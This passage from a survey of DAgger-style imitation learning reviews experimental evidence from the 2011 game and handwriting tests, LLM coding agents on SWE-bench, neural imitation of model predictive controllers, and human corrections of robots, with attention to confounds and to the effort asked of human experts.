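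Other guarantees depend on designing the expert or the controller for stability. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) requires stability only over short sequences of local feedback controllers, and only for states near the intended path. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) starts from a planner. Such planners often switch abruptly between actions near a constraint, which violates the smoothness assumption, so the method adds a logarithmic penalty that makes the planner respond gradually. Its end-to-end guarantee assumes that the engineer has chosen settings that make the planner stabilise the system.

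## What happened when the method was tested?

The 2011 theorem predicts how a controller's mistakes grow with the task length T. Testing this would require training on the same task at several lengths, as Foster and colleagues did for cloning. Ross and colleagues didn't do this in their three experiments, and neither did the researchers who recently applied DAgger to coding agents, a pendulum and household robots. Their results can show whether the expert's answers on the learner's own states help, which is a weaker claim. Several of the comparisons also changed other things.

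### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. A human expert supplied the steering as a joystick position between −1 and 1. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear controller learned to steer it from the game image, updating the steering five times a second. They counted how often the kart fell off the track per lap.

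With cloning, the number of falls didn't drop as the training data grew, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and the policy learned little from them about recovery. SMILe and DAgger each trained for 20 rounds of one lap. After the last round, SMILe's kart still fell about twice a lap, partly because SMILe chooses randomly between policies. DAgger's kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15.

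This comparison is fairly clean, since every method used the same expert and the same type of controller. The conditions under which Foster and colleagues proved that cloning does well probably don't hold here, because a weighted sum of pixel colours is unlikely to reproduce a human driver's behaviour, however many laps it learns from.

In Super Mario Bros., Mario runs through a stage, jumping over gaps, enemies and obstacles. The expert was the planning program that could read the game's internal state. Four linear classifiers, one for each button (left, right, jump and speed), learned to copy the expert. Each round added 5,000 data points, enough for about 33 complete stages. The score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, finished or ran out of time. A full stage was about 4,250 units long.

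Cloning scored low and stopped improving because the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to one, and adding more recordings didn't fill that gap. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labelled those states with the buttons that would free him, and later policies learned to press them. The spot next to an obstacle is like state s2 in the three-state example, because the expert never enters it and the cloned policy gets stuck there.

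When the planner acted only in the first round, DAgger reached 2,980 units, about 70% of a stage. Halving the planner's share of the actions each round raised this to 3,030. Reducing it by a tenth each round slowed learning so much that the score was still rising at round 20. The penalty in Theorem 4.1 is smallest for the first schedule, but it doesn't include the benefit of varied data. Ross and colleagues suggest that halving did slightly better because the planner's occasional actions free Mario when he is stuck, so he reaches new states instead of repeating the same one.

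The third experiment was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words with an average of eight letters. The program read each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own prediction for the previous one. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter, which corresponds to cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small because the words are short and only 26 of the 154 inputs depend on earlier predictions, which limits how much mistakes can multiply. SEARN did about as well as DAgger even when it replaced its whole policy in every round, a setting that was unstable in Mario.

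### Coding agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that fix software bugs. The model receives a description of a bug, searches and edits the project's files over up to 100 turns, and succeeds if its final patch passes the tests. The two student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The table shows the share of 466 tasks that each student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub problems.

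| Training method | Who acts during data collection | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | Student | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger variant | Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | Random choice at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

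In both DAgger versions, the teacher labels every state, whether the teacher or the student is acting. With the 4B student, the turn-by-turn version solved 18 more tasks than on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues think distillation does worse because a weak student's early runs often go wrong quickly, so much of the teacher's feedback is about hopeless situations.

Other differences could have contributed. Fine-tuning used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while DAgger collected 512 runs in each of five rounds and kept every run that ended in a valid submission. The learning rates differed too. When the researchers matched the amount of training data for the 4B student, DAgger still led fine-tuning by 26% to 19% on a subset of 100 tasks. Distillation had the same training budget as DAgger but a different loss.

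The method also differs from the 2011 algorithm. Each round trains on the newest runs instead of an accumulated dataset, and the teacher's share of the turns starts at 100% and never falls below 60%. At 60%, the student has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking all of the next ten turns, but in use it has to take every turn. Because the teacher's share stays so far above 1/T, the theorem's mixing penalty is also too large for the guarantee to be informative.

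The researchers also measured something closer to the on-policy loss in the theorem. They let the 4B student work alone on 100 tasks and measured its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the states it reached. With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

The students are much smaller than their teacher and probably can't reproduce it, so these results don't contradict the theorems in favour of cloning.

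### Fast copies of slow planners

Engineers control many machines with *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step, a program computes the best sequence of actions for a short period ahead, executes the first action and starts again. These calculations can be too slow for a fast machine. A neural network that imitates the program is much faster, and during training the program can label as many states as computing time allows.

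De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC program that swings a pendulum upright in the shortest possible time. The program could take 0.7 seconds per decision, while the network never took more than a millisecond on a graphics processor. Both controllers succeeded in 91.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, only the network succeeded in 4.2%, and only the program succeeded in 4.3%. The network also swung up and balanced a real pendulum.

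Their data-collection experiment tested a way to choose which of the learner's states to label. A second output of the network predicts the time left until the pendulum is upright. On the fastest path, this prediction should fall by one with each time step, so if it stalls or jumps, the network has probably made a consequential mistake nearby. Querying the program around such points matched DAgger's failure rate with less than half the data and about a third of the training time. The researchers didn't train a network on ordinary recordings alone, so their results don't show how much training on the learner's own states helped.

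Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Meets Speed*, used a form of DAgger to train a neural network on the expert's cost-to-go instead of its actions. Their controller runs model predictive control (MPC) but plans 3 steps ahead instead of 30, and the network estimates the cost beyond those 3 steps. On a small embedded computer, the average time per decision for a simulated quadrotor fell from 2.2 seconds to about 0.01 seconds. The controller was safe at all 10,000 test points near obstacles, while a network that imitated the MPC's actions directly was safe at about half.

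That safety comes from constraints that the MPC enforces at every step. On a desktop computer, the three-step version was just as safe without the network, although it steered poorly. Wang and colleagues restate the uT bound in an appendix, but none of their experiments compares training with and without aggregated data. Their network's training loss also measures errors in predicted cost, whereas the bound is based on the number of wrong actions.

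### People correcting robots

When the expert is a person, many robot researchers use human-gated DAgger, in which the operator decides when to take over. The new training data usually include only the states where the operator was in control, unlike in the 2011 algorithm.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, ran a well-matched comparison on eight manipulation tasks. Starting from the same recordings, they added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which the robot acted and an operator corrected it. The average success rate was 25.6% at first, 58.3% with the added demonstrations and 93.9% with the corrected runs. A corrected run also contained fewer expert actions than a demonstration, because the robot did part of the work.

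The two groups differed in more than the source of the states. The operator chose which moments to correct, and the researchers retrained the policy after every 25 corrected runs. In two simulated tasks, which separate some of these effects, a person decided when to intervene but a motion-planning program carried out the corrections.

| Data added to the original recordings | Picking up strawberries | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio |
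|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| 100 demonstrations | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| 100 corrected runs in one batch | 89.2% | 80.0% |
| 100 corrected runs over four rounds | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| The same, but also training on the policy's own actions | 10.8% | 88.0% |

Most of the gain came from a single batch of corrections, and retraining between rounds added 3.6 and 10 points. In the last row, the policy also learned to repeat its own unaided actions, including its mistakes. This was disastrous on the strawberry task, so training on states from the learner's runs can do harm when the expert's answers for those states are missing.

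The eight tasks vary in length, but they provide little evidence about how mistakes grow with T. Corrections beat demonstrations by 30 percentage points on the four real household tasks, which took 83 seconds on average, and by 34 points on two real tasks of about 24 seconds. The two groups of tasks also used different robots and types of policy.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied when people should step in. Operators either watched the robot directly or wore a headset that showed its planned path, which let them take over before an error. With human-gated DAgger, early corrections gave no consistent advantage in success rates. But policies trained on late corrections made roughly ten times as many recovery motions when there was no error to fix as those trained on early ones. Late corrections were still useful, since human-gated DAgger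 did best on all four tasks when trained on a mixture of early and late corrections.

The same researchers also corrected a large pretrained robot model. Five episodes with late corrections raised its average success rate from about 32% to 58%. They didn't compare this with five additional ordinary demonstrations, so some of the gain may just come from more data.

### The burden on the expert

In the kart experiment, labelling 20 laps at five labels a second amounts to a little over an hour of continuous steering. After the first lap, the kart followed the learner's commands, not the expert's, which makes steering awkward for the expert. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the car doesn't respond, the driver may keep turning, and the label will then be wrong. The guarantees for noisy experts may not cover such systematic errors.

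*Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that having an expert label actions without controlling the robot is also a safety risk on real hardware. Human-gated DAgger reduces the risk but requires one person to watch each robot continuously. The paper's system requests human help only when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force, so one person can supervise several robots.

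Correcting a robot can be less work than controlling it throughout, as *Pixel-UMI* (2026) notes for folding boxes and hanging up jackets, where the policy already produces roughly the right motion. The work also shrinks as the policy improves. In the eight-task study by Ai and colleagues, the time under human control per run fell by 72% over four rounds. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding robot, recommends using the intervention rate to judge whether to collect more corrections. But operators still have to watch when they aren't intervening, and Ai and colleagues didn't measure that time. An equal number of runs therefore doesn't mean equal human effort.

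*RoboPocket* (2026) lets people collect corrections without running the robot. A phone displays what the current policy would do, and the user demonstrates something better near the predicted failure. On four tasks, this was up to twice as data-efficient as adding ordinary demonstrations.

Experts make mistakes even when they are in control, because operating a robot remotely is difficult. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), operators succeeded only about 40% of the time at a precise insertion task with the default controls. Their success rate rose when the robot moved less for each hand movement. Engineers can discard a failed demonstration and record another, but a failure that arises while the policy is acting is harder to reproduce, so the correction has to work the first time.

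In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot learns from beginners' corrections. Fourteen novices supplied corrections for one of two tasks, scooping almonds into a bag or putting a can in a cupboard. After training on the novices' takeovers, the almond-scooping robot failed every test run, though it had sometimes succeeded before that training. With corrections from two experienced operators, who were also co-authors, human-gated DAgger succeeded 15% of the time on the almond task and 40% on the cupboard task.

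They then had the robot execute a weighted average of the operator's and the policy's commands during each correction, giving the operator more weight when the two disagreed or the policy was uncertain. With the experienced operators, success rose to 50% and 70% on the two tasks, with 20 test runs each. The novices' blended corrections also improved the robot on both tasks, but by less. Novices finished the tasks faster with blending, although there was no clear difference in how demanding they found the work.

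*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) uses a similar idea, letting a person push the robot while its policy keeps running. On two tasks, a separate correction network trained on these small adjustments outperformed the alternatives, including full takeovers and new demonstrations.

Blending the human's command with the policy's makes the training target partly the current policy's own action, so the target shifts whenever the policy does, while the 2011 theorem compares the learner with a fixed expert. In a simulated coffee-making task, the success rate after three rounds was 23% when training used only the human part of each command and 27% when it used the blended command.
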